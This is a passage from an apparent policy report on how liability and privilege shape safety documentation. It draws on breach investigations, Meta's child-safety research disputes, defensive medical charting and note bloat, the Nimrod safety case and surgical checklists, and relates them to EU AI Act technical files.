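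Investigators thought leaving recommendations unwritten did real damage. Staff who hear recommendations in a meeting may leave before anyone carries them out, and IT managers have no report to support a request for a bigger budget. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 network addresses over the phone. Many of the lawyers, however, thought spoken advice was enough.

The study describes practices well, but Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show how common they are. They mostly approached breach specialists and left out companies' own general counsels. They also did not measure whether firms without reports suffered more attacks later. The investigators who complained are partly paid for writing reports.

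Security assessments that firms commission before any breach are a closer match for mandatory AI documentation, because both are part of ordinary business. Courts rarely treat them as privileged. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold audits from the two years before its breach, the judge did not allow it, even though lawyers had supervised the work. Most interviewees thought that fear of disclosure seldom stops firms from commissioning assessments, because the benefits of better security far outweigh the risk. Instead, lawyers soften the text by removing alarming language and bright red "high-risk" labels, and one told the assessors to leave a damning report in draft. Firms that must write an Annex IV file will probably do much the same, testing their systems and then describing the results as blandly as they can.

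A firm that wants to keep a report privileged also has a reason to withhold it from the engineers and managers who could act on it. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) warns that courts may take wide distribution inside a firm as a sign that the report served a business purpose, which weakens the claim to privilege.

In September 2025 six whistleblowers from Meta made more serious allegations. According to *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025), a statement from Whistleblower Aid, which represents them, Meta deleted or doctored research showing that children, some aged 10 or younger, met grooming, sexual harassment and violence in its virtual reality and other products. Researchers told the Senate that Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive studies (*Former Meta researchers testify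 company buried child safety studies*, Agence France-Presse, 2025). One of them, Sattizahn (2025), told senators in writing that Meta erased evidence from one interview because it was "too risky", although the child's mother had consented to the research.

Meta rejects the allegations and said the whistleblowers had "stitched together" their claims (Crouse, 2025, *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?*). It also said that it had never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had produced research on young people's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn replied that nobody had alleged a blanket ban.

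Courts have since seen some of Meta's internal documents in lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In October 2025 a D.C. Superior Court judge ordered Meta to hand over exchanges between its lawyers and researchers. Attorney-client privilege did not protect them because the judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought legal advice to hide possible liability or commit fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes the finding that lawyers told researchers to "remove" and "block" parts of their work to limit liability. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions".

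Other judges have been more cautious. In January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that the fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta research documents (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). That July the D.C. Court of Appeals let the October order stand, but only because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Neither decision settles whether Meta committed fraud.

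Milder advice is common. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026), which supports Meta, cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*.

### Protected channels

One remedy is to stop opponents and regulators from using certain documents against the people who write them. The oldest well-known scheme is in aviation, where NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, and the aviation regulator does not use them to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection excludes accidents and crimes, and it covers only the report, so investigators can still look into the event itself.

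American hospitals have a similar channel under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. When a hospital analyses a medical error and sends the analysis to a registered patient safety organisation, patients who sue generally cannot obtain it, though they can still get their charts and other original records. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use this channel to withhold reports that state law required it to keep. If courts elsewhere applied the same reasoning to AI, a developer could protect its voluntary analysis but not its mandatory technical documentation.

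The objection is that secrecy protects firms at the expense of the people they hurt. If a privilege had covered the test on dark skin, the user of the mole app might never have proved their case, and doctors would have had no reason to warn other patients. A firm could also deliberately send its most damaging documents through the protected channel.

Schwarcz and colleagues try to meet this objection with a proposal that would keep material from a breach investigation confidential, whether or not a lawyer ran the investigation, but require the firm to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. The mole app's maker would have to publish the miss rates for each skin type, while its engineers' frank discussion of what went wrong would stay confidential. The line between the two is not always clear, because a statement like "The app isn't ready for dark skin" is both a finding and an opinion.

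Viscusi instead proposes a safe harbour, or legal protection for firms that follow set steps. A company that analysed a safety measure using the government's method and the government's value for a human life could present the analysis in its defence, and the other side could not introduce it separately. The company would lose this protection if it rejected a safety measure that the analysis favoured, which gives it a reason to act on what it finds. But the company makes the calculation itself, so it could choose assumptions that count against the safety measure. Viscusi suggests that companies could file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for approval, which would help if the department had the staff to check them.

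Schwarcz's approach seems better suited to AI, because outsiders can check disclosed test results more easily than they can check a firm's cost calculation.

### Rewarding the document or its contents

The table shows what earns a firm protection under each rule, and whether that depends on what the document contains.

| Rule | What earns the protection | Do the contents matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 presumption, now repealed | Completing the required assessments and programme | Very little |
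| Texas presumption of reasonable care | Nothing | No |
| Texas defence for discovered violations | Finding the violation through testing, review or feedback | Yes, but the firm need not act on them |
| Following a regulation, US negligence law | Meeting the regulation | Yes, because the jury can read the document |
| Federal approval of a medical device | Passing the regulator's review | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No document does; withholding evidence makes things worse | Yes, as evidence about the product |
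| Lawyers' privilege | Involving lawyers and limiting the readers | No |
| Viscusi's proposed safe harbour | Using the government's method and following the result | Yes |

Colorado's presumption came closest to the law in the invented release example, which protected any firm with a complete file, but no court ever applied the presumption. The AI laws now in place offer little protection for paperwork alone, and the European rules offer none. Legal privilege is the larger concern, because it protects reports best when few people read them. Ordinary negligence law favors a firm that finds and fixes a problem, but the firm may have to go through a trial to benefit.

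## What has fear of malpractice suits done to medical records?

Lawyers who handle data breaches often tell their clients to write less, but doctors are usually told to write more, on the theory that a jury will assume that anything missing from the chart never happened. The advice differs because a hospital must keep a chart on every patient, and a patient who sues can get a copy, so a doctor gains little by writing less. A developer who must write an Annex IV file is in a similar position, and decades of medical records show what people write under those conditions.

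### What doctors report and what they do

Clinicians practise defensive medicine when they change the care they give to make lawsuits or complaints less likely. Researchers call it assurance behaviour when clinicians add tests or treatment of little medical value, and avoidance behaviour when they stay away from risky procedures or from patients who seem likely to sue.

The best-known survey dates from May 2003, when the malpractice insurance market was unstable. David Studdert and colleagues questioned Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including neurosurgery and obstetrics. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*, a summary of their 2005 paper, reports that 824 doctors (65%) replied and that 93% of them said they practised defensive medicine. Asked about their most recent defensive act, 43% described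 a scan that the patient did not need. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for example by giving up trauma surgery.

These figures count doctors, so they don't measure how much of anyone's care was defensive. The doctors were also judging their own motives, and those with the least confidence in their insurance reported the most defensive practice. Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues (2024) note in *Defensive healthcare practice* that answers to such surveys can vary a good deal with the wording of the question.

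*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared American states that limited malpractice liability in the 1980s with states that did not. It covered nearly all older patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, who entered hospital with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Where states limited liability directly, for example by capping damages, hospital spending on these patients over the following year fell by 5 to 9% compared with the trend elsewhere, while deaths and serious complications hardly changed. Reforms that limited liability only indirectly had no substantial effect on spending. In *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (1999), Kessler estimated that the extra treatment cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient alive a year later.

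States that change their laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect spending. Frakes and Gruber (2019) reduced this problem by studying the American military health system. Active-duty soldiers cannot sue over treatment at a military hospital but can sue over treatment at a civilian one, while their families can sue in either case. The study compared soldiers' care on and off base, then made the same comparison for patients who could always sue, to account for other differences between the hospitals. It also followed soldiers who gained the right to sue when the military closed their base hospital.

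By both methods, hospital spending was roughly 5% lower when patients could not sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version, adds that the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013 and that diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Patients who could not sue did no worse on measures such as deaths and readmissions. Frakes and Gruber call this evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, which removes one reason to order tests, and soldiers are healthier than most patients.

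The 93% and 5% figures are compatible, because nearly every doctor may practise some defensive medicine while it accounts for a small part of hospital spending. The extra tests probably provided little useful information, since patients did about as well without them, though death and readmission are crude measures. Lorenc and colleagues cite a review of studies on malpractice reform, about half of which found lower spending and half of which found no significant effect.

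### Writing for protection

Neither pair of economists measured what doctors wrote. The best source on that is a review by Lorenc and colleagues of studies in which clinicians talked at length about lawsuits and complaints. They found 17 studies, ten of them about childbirth and only one from the United States. Clinicians mentioned extra documentation more often than any other change. Apart from caesarean sections, they could name few treatments they had given for defensive reasons, but they agreed that they were documenting more.

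Obstetricians in Switzerland complained that they spent more time on administration than on patient care, and clinicians felt that the emphasis on "correct" records came at the expense of emotional support in particular. A few clinicians saw benefits, because the thought of a complaint had made them explain more to patients and take more care over consent.

A midwife in New Zealand said, "You write screeds and screeds to cover yourself." Since 1974 New Zealand has paid injured patients from a public fund and barred most lawsuits for damages, so this midwife had little reason to fear being sued, though midwives there can still face complaints and professional discipline. Across the 17 studies, few clinicians described being sued themselves, and many seemed to be reacting to stories about colleagues.

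The paperwork also had causes other than lawsuits. Danish family doctors complained of "limitless, meaningless documentation" that the government wanted for quality appraisal, such as long lists of symptoms the patient did not have. Lorenc and colleagues conclude that documentation has many causes, so fear of litigation alone cannot explain it. Their review may overrepresent clinicians with strong feelings about the subject, who are more likely to volunteer for such interviews.

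More recent studies outside the review fit the same pattern. For *Defensive Nursing Practices Among Nurses Working in Private Hospitals*, Eren and Demir (2026) surveyed 394 nurses in Türkiye. Of these, 94.5% said they "frequently" or "always" kept records in more detail, while fewer than 8% said they often avoided patients who might sue. But good nurses keep detailed records anyway, and Eren and Demir did not ask why these nurses did. For *The lived experiences of UK physiotherapists involved in Cauda Equina Syndrome litigation*, Yeowell, Leech and colleagues (2023) interviewed physiotherapists about lawsuits over a rare spinal emergency. One who had gone through a case now worded records more carefully and wrote more detail. Another, who had never been part of one, admitted to "over-documenting" and found it stressful.

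### Longer notes, more copied text

Clinicians call the result "note bloat", meaning notes that grow longer with repeated or unhelpful text. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, measured it in 2.7 million notes from office visits at a teaching hospital in Oregon. The median note grew 60%, from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. The median share of a note that repeated, word for word, the same author's previous note on the same patient rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

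By a rough calculation from these medians, repeated text grew from about 190 words per note in 2009 to 380 in 2018, while new text grew from about 210 words to 265. Doctors were adding some information, but most of the growth was repetition. In 2018 they typed only 29% of the text themselves. Another 15% was copied, and 56% came from templates, which fill in standard phrases or pull in data such as medication lists.

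Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, studied all 104 million notes on nearly two million adult patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system from 2015 to 2020. They counted text as duplicate if a run of ten words had already appeared in the patient's record, whoever wrote it. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicate, and a little under half of the duplicate text came from notes by someone else.

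The duplicate share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but this probably exaggerates the trend. The data began in January 2015, so the earliest notes had little to match, and the hospitals changed their inpatient record software in 2017. The overall share is harder to dismiss. A doctor with ten typical patients in a day would face about 43,000 words of records, roughly half of them duplicated.

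Steinkamp and colleagues do not blame clinicians for copying old text into new notes. The software makes each clinician start a new document at each visit, and few have time to search the old ones, so copying is the main way to keep an important fact visible. The researchers warn that a ban on copying would scatter facts across hundreds of short notes. They would prefer one document that the whole team edits, with a history of changes for legal purposes.

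### Lawsuits or billing?

Billing rules are a strong alternative to fear of lawsuits as an explanation for long medical notes. American insurers pay for an office visit according to its level, and until 2021 the level depended partly on how much of the patient's history and examination the note contained, so a doctor who wrote down more could charge more.

Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, interviewed 15 surgeons and other clinicians at an American teaching hospital and watched their teams work for about 100 hours. The clinicians mainly blamed unclear billing rules for excess documentation. "A good note is one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" said one surgeon. Another, who had built the department's templates around the rules, found them arbitrary because a skin examination did not count unless it appeared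 as a separate item. Several clinicians thought they had to organise notes by body system when no rule required it.

The same study gives examples of the damage. One resident (a doctor in training) had copied the previous day's note, which still listed a feeding tube the team had since removed. A surgeon noticed that a note described skin staples the surgeon never uses, but had no time to correct it. A nurse practitioner assumed that "nobody is going to read my note fully" and so put the effort into presenting the case aloud.

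Lee and colleagues studied one hospital, and they were looking at how surgeons make decisions rather than how they think about lawsuits. Billing and fear of lawsuits may also be hard to separate as motives. Lee and colleagues describe the rules behind the templates as "financial-legal", so a surgeon filling in the skin examination may be thinking of both the insurer and the jury. *Practice Efficiency in Dermatology* cites a study in which American notes were three to five times as long as those in other countries and attributes the difference to billing, but American doctors also have unusual reason to worry about lawsuits.

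In January 2021 the government and the American Medical Association stopped using the length of the history and examination to set the price of an office visit. The price now depends on how difficult the medical decisions are or how much time the doctor spent. Malpractice law stayed the same. If billing rules had been the main reason for long notes, notes should have become shorter.

Notes did not get shorter after coding changes meant to reduce documentation. *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022) covers 303,547 American clinicians from September 2020 to April 2021. Visits billed at the highest level immediately rose by 24%, but the average length of notes did not change. A few months might be too short for old habits to fade, but Epic Research's *Two years after coding changes sought to decrease documentation notes remain bloated* covers a longer period. In 1.7 billion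 notes, the average length rose by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, while the time doctors spent writing each note fell by 11.1%. Epic sells the record software, but this finding is awkward for the company.

Doctors using another company's software also saved little time. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, followed 18,392 physicians in four specialties and found that documentation took 7 to 16 seconds less per visit a year after the change.

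The change did have some effect on the doctors themselves. In *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (2025), Maisel, Thombley and colleagues surveyed 87 primary care doctors in San Francisco, and 84% said they put less effort into the "review of systems", a standard set of questions about every part of the body. Those who answered both before and after the change also rated their notes as slightly more useful for care and less for billing, moving from 5.7 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. The American Medical Association, which helped design the new rules, paid for the study. Measured writing time barely changed and did not correspond to what the doctors said, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys of defensive medicine too.

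A doctor worried about lawsuits has no reason to delete a line recording a normal heartbeat just because the insurer no longer needs it, but a doctor who has used the same template for ten years may also never think to delete it. The data don't show which reason explains why notes stayed long. In a post for Penn LDI, a health economics institute, Apathy favours habit as the explanation. Clinicians who did shorten their notes did so mostly by trimming templates, which accounted for 55 to 64% of the reduction, and Apathy found that this saved little time. Template text takes the writer almost no effort to keep, but it gives the reader more to get through.

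Progress notes on cancer patients grew by about 500 characters after patients gained access to them, according to *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?*. In April 2021 a federal rule gave most American patients this access, which may explain part of the growth that Epic Research measured. Some of the added text is useful. In *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care*, clinicians said they explained a change of medication to the patient, where they would have written "Dose increased" for a colleague.

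Neither lawsuits nor billing alone explains the growth, because both existed long before 2009 and the billing rules changed little until 2021. Rule and colleagues found that clinicians newer to the Oregon hospital wrote longer notes than those who had been there for years, as did doctors in training, which suggests that people learn to write long notes as they learn the software. Most likely, billing rules put much of the text into the templates, and habit and fear of lawsuits keep people from removing it.

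### Does the chart protect the doctor?

Keeping detailed records might still be worthwhile for doctors if it helped them win lawsuits. In *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice*, Ghaith, Moore and colleagues (2022) searched a legal database for American lawsuits in which documentation mattered. They cite an estimate from earlier work that 10 to 20% of malpractice suits involve documentation problems. In that work, 70% of the cases with such problems involved missing documentation, 22% inaccurate content and 18% poor mechanics, such as illegible or late entries. Some cases had more than one problem.

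Missing entries are therefore the largest risk, and a frightened doctor who writes more is not being irrational. The cases show which entries mattered.

| What the record contained | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a call to a neurologist | A patient with a headache died of a brain haemorrhage. The doctor said the neurologist had advised against more tests; the neurologist did not remember the call. | $44 million award |
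| A signed form for leaving against medical advice | The patient died of a ruptured aneurysm days later. Little else showed that the doctor had explained the danger. | $9 million verdict |
| A consent form that listed the complication but had no time on it | The patient said she received it minutes before surgery. | $3.5 million award |
| A normal examination by the doctor | The patient died of internal bleeding. A nurse had written on arrival that he was "cool, moist, and mottled". | $800,000 award |
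| Details that the doctor added after the patient's death | The software's log showed when the doctor had entered them. | $3 million settlement |

In the first case, a line with the neurologist's name, the time and the advice might have changed the outcome, but another page of normal findings would not have. Signed forms gave doctors less protection than they expected because courts wanted evidence of the conversation behind them. But in a case over a fatal heart attack, the jury held the doctor responsible for only half the damages because the patient had signed a form before leaving.

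Text that doctors add without thinking can hurt them in court. A template may record "no chest pain" for a patient who came in with chest pain, and the patient's lawyer can use the mistake to persuade a jury that the doctor was careless about everything else. *The Electronic Medical Record and Fraudulent Billing* (Hoffer, 2023) describes a neurosurgeon's letter that reported normal eye and rectal examinations. The patient remembered only having his legs lifted, his knees tapped and his scan reviewed. Hoffer, a physician, considers such notes fraud. They would also help the patient's side in a lawsuit.

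Changing a record late is worse for the doctor. Record software logs the time of nearly every edit. In some courts, a doctor who altered a chart must prove that the care did no harm, whereas normally the patient would have to prove that it did. Some insurers refuse to cover a doctor who altered a record.

Ghaith and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate problems, so they can't show how often a chart helps. Lawyers often decide whether to take a case by reading the chart, and a good chart may prevent lawsuits that no database records. Extra tests may protect doctors as well. *Defensive Medicine*, a review, cites a study of hospital doctors in which those with higher spending faced claims at a rate of 0.3% a year, against 1.5% for those who spent less. The two groups may have had different patients, and the study measured spending rather than documentation. Ghaith and colleagues advise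 doctors to document more effectively instead of documenting more.

### What carries over to AI documents

The largest difference between a chart and an AI file is that the people who write charts also use them. During rounds at the hospital that Lee and colleagues studied, a resident said a patient had a hole in the first part of the large bowel. The senior surgeon checked the operative note, found that the hole was in the small bowel, and corrected the plan for monitoring the patient. The chart was full of copied text, but it still informed that decision because someone needed the information that morning. Clinicians also find mistakes this way, but do not always have time to fix them.

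Most model documentation is not used daily, as medical records are. An engineer who wants to know how a model performs can run a test or check the team's experiment records, and a regulator may never ask for the Annex IV file, so an error in it could go uncorrected for years. Model cards for American hospital software may be an exception, because clinicians are among their intended readers.

AI developers are likely to copy old documentation too. Article 11 requires them to keep the file current, and the quickest way to document version three of a model is to start from the file for version two. A test result that no longer holds can end up in the new file, just as the feeding tube ended up in the next day's note. Developers face less time pressure than surgeons because they write one file per system rather than several notes a day, but they also have less reason to check.

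The nine points of Annex IV could affect AI files the way billing rules affected notes. People who are unsure what a rule demands tend to include anything that might count, as the surgeons did with their skin examinations. American experience suggests that easing the requirements will not shorten the files on its own. The European Commission's simplified form for smaller firms has a better chance of shortening them, because it replaces the template. Rule and colleagues cite a study across several hospitals in which a standard template, together with training, led residents to write shorter and better notes.

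Doctors' fear of lawsuits may be a poor guide to how firms behave. A doctor is accused personally, and many of the clinicians interviewed described shame and isolation more than money, while a company has lawyers who can estimate the cost of a claim. Still, the New Zealand midwives kept writing to protect themselves even though their country has very few malpractice suits. If engineers respond to complaints and internal blame the same way, a safe harbour that limits only what the firm pays in court may do little to make their reports more candid.

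Software that drafts documents could make the problem worse. Doctors have begun using AI "scribes" that listen to a visit and write the note. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, 15 of the 18 comments doctors made about the length of these notes were negative, and one called the tool "too verbose". AI developers can generate their own files just as easily, and fewer people will read those files and object to their length.

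## Does mandatory safety paperwork reduce accidents in other industries?

Doctors keep charts mainly to treat patients, and the charts' use in court is a by-product. Nuclear operators, air forces, surgical teams and banks have to write documents whose stated purpose is to prevent harm, so their records are more comparable to the Annex IV file. The most relevant of the five tests here are whether the document was finished before the decision, whether it could reach an unfavorable conclusion, and whether someone with the power to act received it. Accident figures also matter, where they exist.

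### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear site must have one for any operation that may affect safety. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), traces the reasoning from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a statement that someone can check, for example that a reactor's fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The argument is the reasoning that supports the claim, and the evidence is the test results, calculations and operating records behind it.

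For the fuel, the argument might be that the metal tubes around it stay intact below a certain temperature, and that the cooling system keeps them below it even if one pump fails. The evidence would include tests on the tubes, a calculation of the temperature after a pump failure, and the pumps' maintenance records. This layout helps a critic find weak points. If the laboratory tested new tubes and the reactor contains ten-year-old ones, the tests no longer support the claim that the tubes will stay intact. Annex IV requires similar materials from AI developers, but none of its nine points requires them to connect the materials in an argument.

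Operators are also supposed to derive their operating limits, maintenance schedules, training and emergency plans from the safety case, so plant staff have a reason to consult it. An operator should have an adequate case before each new stage, such as construction or start-up, and ONR can hold a project at that point. A full review normally takes place at least every ten years. ONR also expects operators to disclose where they used AI to draft the text or build the arguments.

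Safety cases are therefore meant to be written before the decision and to reach people who can stop the work. But ONR's list of symptoms of a poor case, based on past experience, includes arguments that the operator "bolted on" after making the decision.

### The loss of a Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan about eleven minutes after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel most probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a hot air duct in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. The manufacturers had created this danger in stages, fitting the first duct in about 1969, another in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

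British regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's original manufacturers, did the first two phases of work on the aircraft's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

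The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) describes the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish" (executive summary, reproduced in full in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot ducts.

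At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team signed off the reports without reading them carefully, and QinetiQ's staff signed without reading any of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, a hot duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but XV230 flew for almost two more years.

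The Nimrod's safety case came decades after the design decisions, but in time for the decision that mattered, whether to keep flying the aircraft unchanged. It could also record bad news, since it listed many hazards as open. Hazard H73 resembles the table on page 212 of the hiring software's file, except that nobody had measured the danger from H73. The process failed because the people with the authority to act signed the safety case without looking at it. Haddon-Cave traced this to a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after thirty years of flying.

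The people who might have objected to the safety case had no part in writing it. In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped write it and that very few there knew it existed. According to ONR, the complete file could be accessed from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

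Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. This is a judgement about what would have happened, and his review also contains evidence for a competing explanation. Between 1998 and 2006 the ministry went through repeated reorganisations and tried to cut its support costs by 20% in five years. One former senior officer told the review that by 2004, "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Staff under that pressure might have approved a better document without checking it properly. The physical cause is less doubtful. A military inquiry, a British accident investigation agency and an American one all supported the fuel-and-duct account, although the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records BAE Systems' response that nobody would ever finally determine the cause.

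### Fixing the safety case

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable tools in modern risk management", but he objected to how the armed forces used them. In his account they were often long and obscure, gave trivial hazards the same space as catastrophic ones, and came from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Auditors checked how a company had produced the document but seldom checked whether its contents were right. He thought such documents had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security.

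After two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, Lord Cullen's public inquiry heard that railway companies relied on outside consultants and wrote their safety cases mainly to comply with the regulations. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground. Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, has warned that the biggest trap is treating the document itself as the goal. He also doubts the value of the elaborate diagrams many engineers use to lay out their claims, because a large, colourful chart can make a weak argument look strong.

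Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the documents "Risk Cases", arguing that someone who sets out to write a safety case has already assumed the system is safe. Each type of aircraft would have one short case and one register of risks. The services would write the case themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. Kelly and John McDermid, also at York, similarly suggested changing the main claim from "the system is safe" to "the risks are controlled", with a list of the places where they are not. These changes would make it easier to write a document that reaches an unfavorable conclusion.

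However, people who write the case in-house have more reason to defend the system, even though they know it better. The ministry's own team also believed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that team, not BAE Systems, marked H73 as tolerable. The proposal works only if someone from outside the team reads the result and can challenge it.

The ministry created a separate regulator for military aviation in 2010, and its manual on safety cases now has a chapter on the Nimrod's mistakes. It is harder to tell whether flying became safer as a result. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes a mixed record. In 2016 the RAF grounded its Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious faults in the wiring and cooling systems. A year later, engineers at a seminar on ageing aircraft were still discussing the Sentry's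 insulation blankets, of a type that had spread the fire on an airliner that crashed in 1998. The RAF did use its power to stop the aircraft, but an inspection prompted the decision, and the fleet had become unsafe while the new rules were in force.

In June 2026, after a government review called for a reset, ONR replaced two of its guides on nuclear safety cases with a single one. Its announcement, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), describes the aim as a return to documents that operators use, in place of ones "produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". Seventeen years after Haddon-Cave's review, a regulator with far more expertise than most AI authorities still thought its industry was writing safety cases to satisfy the regulator. The reset also has a commercial purpose, because the government wants new nuclear power stations sooner and at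 lower cost.

Nobody has good figures on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Nuclear accidents are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison, and industries that adopted safety cases usually changed other rules at the same time. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding safety engineering practice*, note that organisations have tried for decades to improve how engineers demonstrate safety, with little apparent effect and surprisingly few studies of why. They also note that the methods recommended by a well-known standard for safety-critical electronics are based on its committee's experience and judgement, not on measured results. The case for the claim-argument-evidence structure therefore rests on reasonable ideas about how people think, with little outcome data to support it.

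### When a plan replaces a precaution

The Nimrod's safety case succeeded only in letting the ministry keep the fleet flying. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, call a document with this function an "enabling device". For example, a building contractor might have to file a risk assessment before digging. Once the form is filed, the digging can start, even if nobody has located the buried power cable.

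Hutchinson and colleagues argue that filling in a safety form can make work more dangerous than having no form. A guess looks more solid once someone has written it into a plan. Writing the plan also makes people feel they have dealt with the problem, so they stop looking for a real solution, whereas a crew without the form might have stayed wary of the hazard. Over time, managers focus on checking that each plan exists and is up to date, and lose sight of the hazards.

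The paper is theoretical, so it cannot show how often this happens. A required form can also stop dangerous work, for example when a safety officer refuses to sign it. The Nimrod's file might have done so if its readers had refused to sign. But the theory applies closely to the AI Act, because Article 11 requires technical documentation before a high-risk system can be sold. A sales team waiting for the file will see it as the last obstacle to the launch, whatever it contains.

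Auditors should catch documents that no longer reflect the actual hazards. Hutchinson and colleagues later studied audits that had missed serious hazards. Their work fits both Power's view of auditing and what the railway inspector told Lord Cullen about paper trails.

In 2018, Drew Rae and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents and activities that are done in the name of safety but do not make the work safer. Clutter accumulates for much the same reason as note bloat in hospitals. Adding a form after an accident is easy, but few managers want to remove one in case another accident follows. Clutter takes up time and makes important warnings harder to find among unimportant ones. The Nimrod file also had this fault, since a fire that could destroy the aircraft appeared in a long list of hazards that nobody had put in order.

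### Surgical checklists

Surgery offers much better evidence, because hospitals perform many operations and count the deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and checks whether the patient has had antibiotics. The first two rounds of checks come before the first cut, and everyone who could stop the operation is in the room to hear if an answer is "no".

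Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a checklist at hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. Several countries then made checklists compulsory. Urbach, Govindarajan and Saskin (2014), in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used the province's mandate to test checklists on a whole population. They compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. Deaths fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and complications hardly changed. No single hospital had a statistically significant fall in deaths.

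Other studies have also disagreed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 of them, including a British study of orthopaedic operations and an American one across seven specialties. Neither found a clear change in deaths, but the American study found that infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%.

| Study | Patients or operations | Deaths before | Deaths after |
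|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight cities | 7,688 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 215,711 | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| British orthopaedic study | 965 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| American study, seven specialties | 6,935 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

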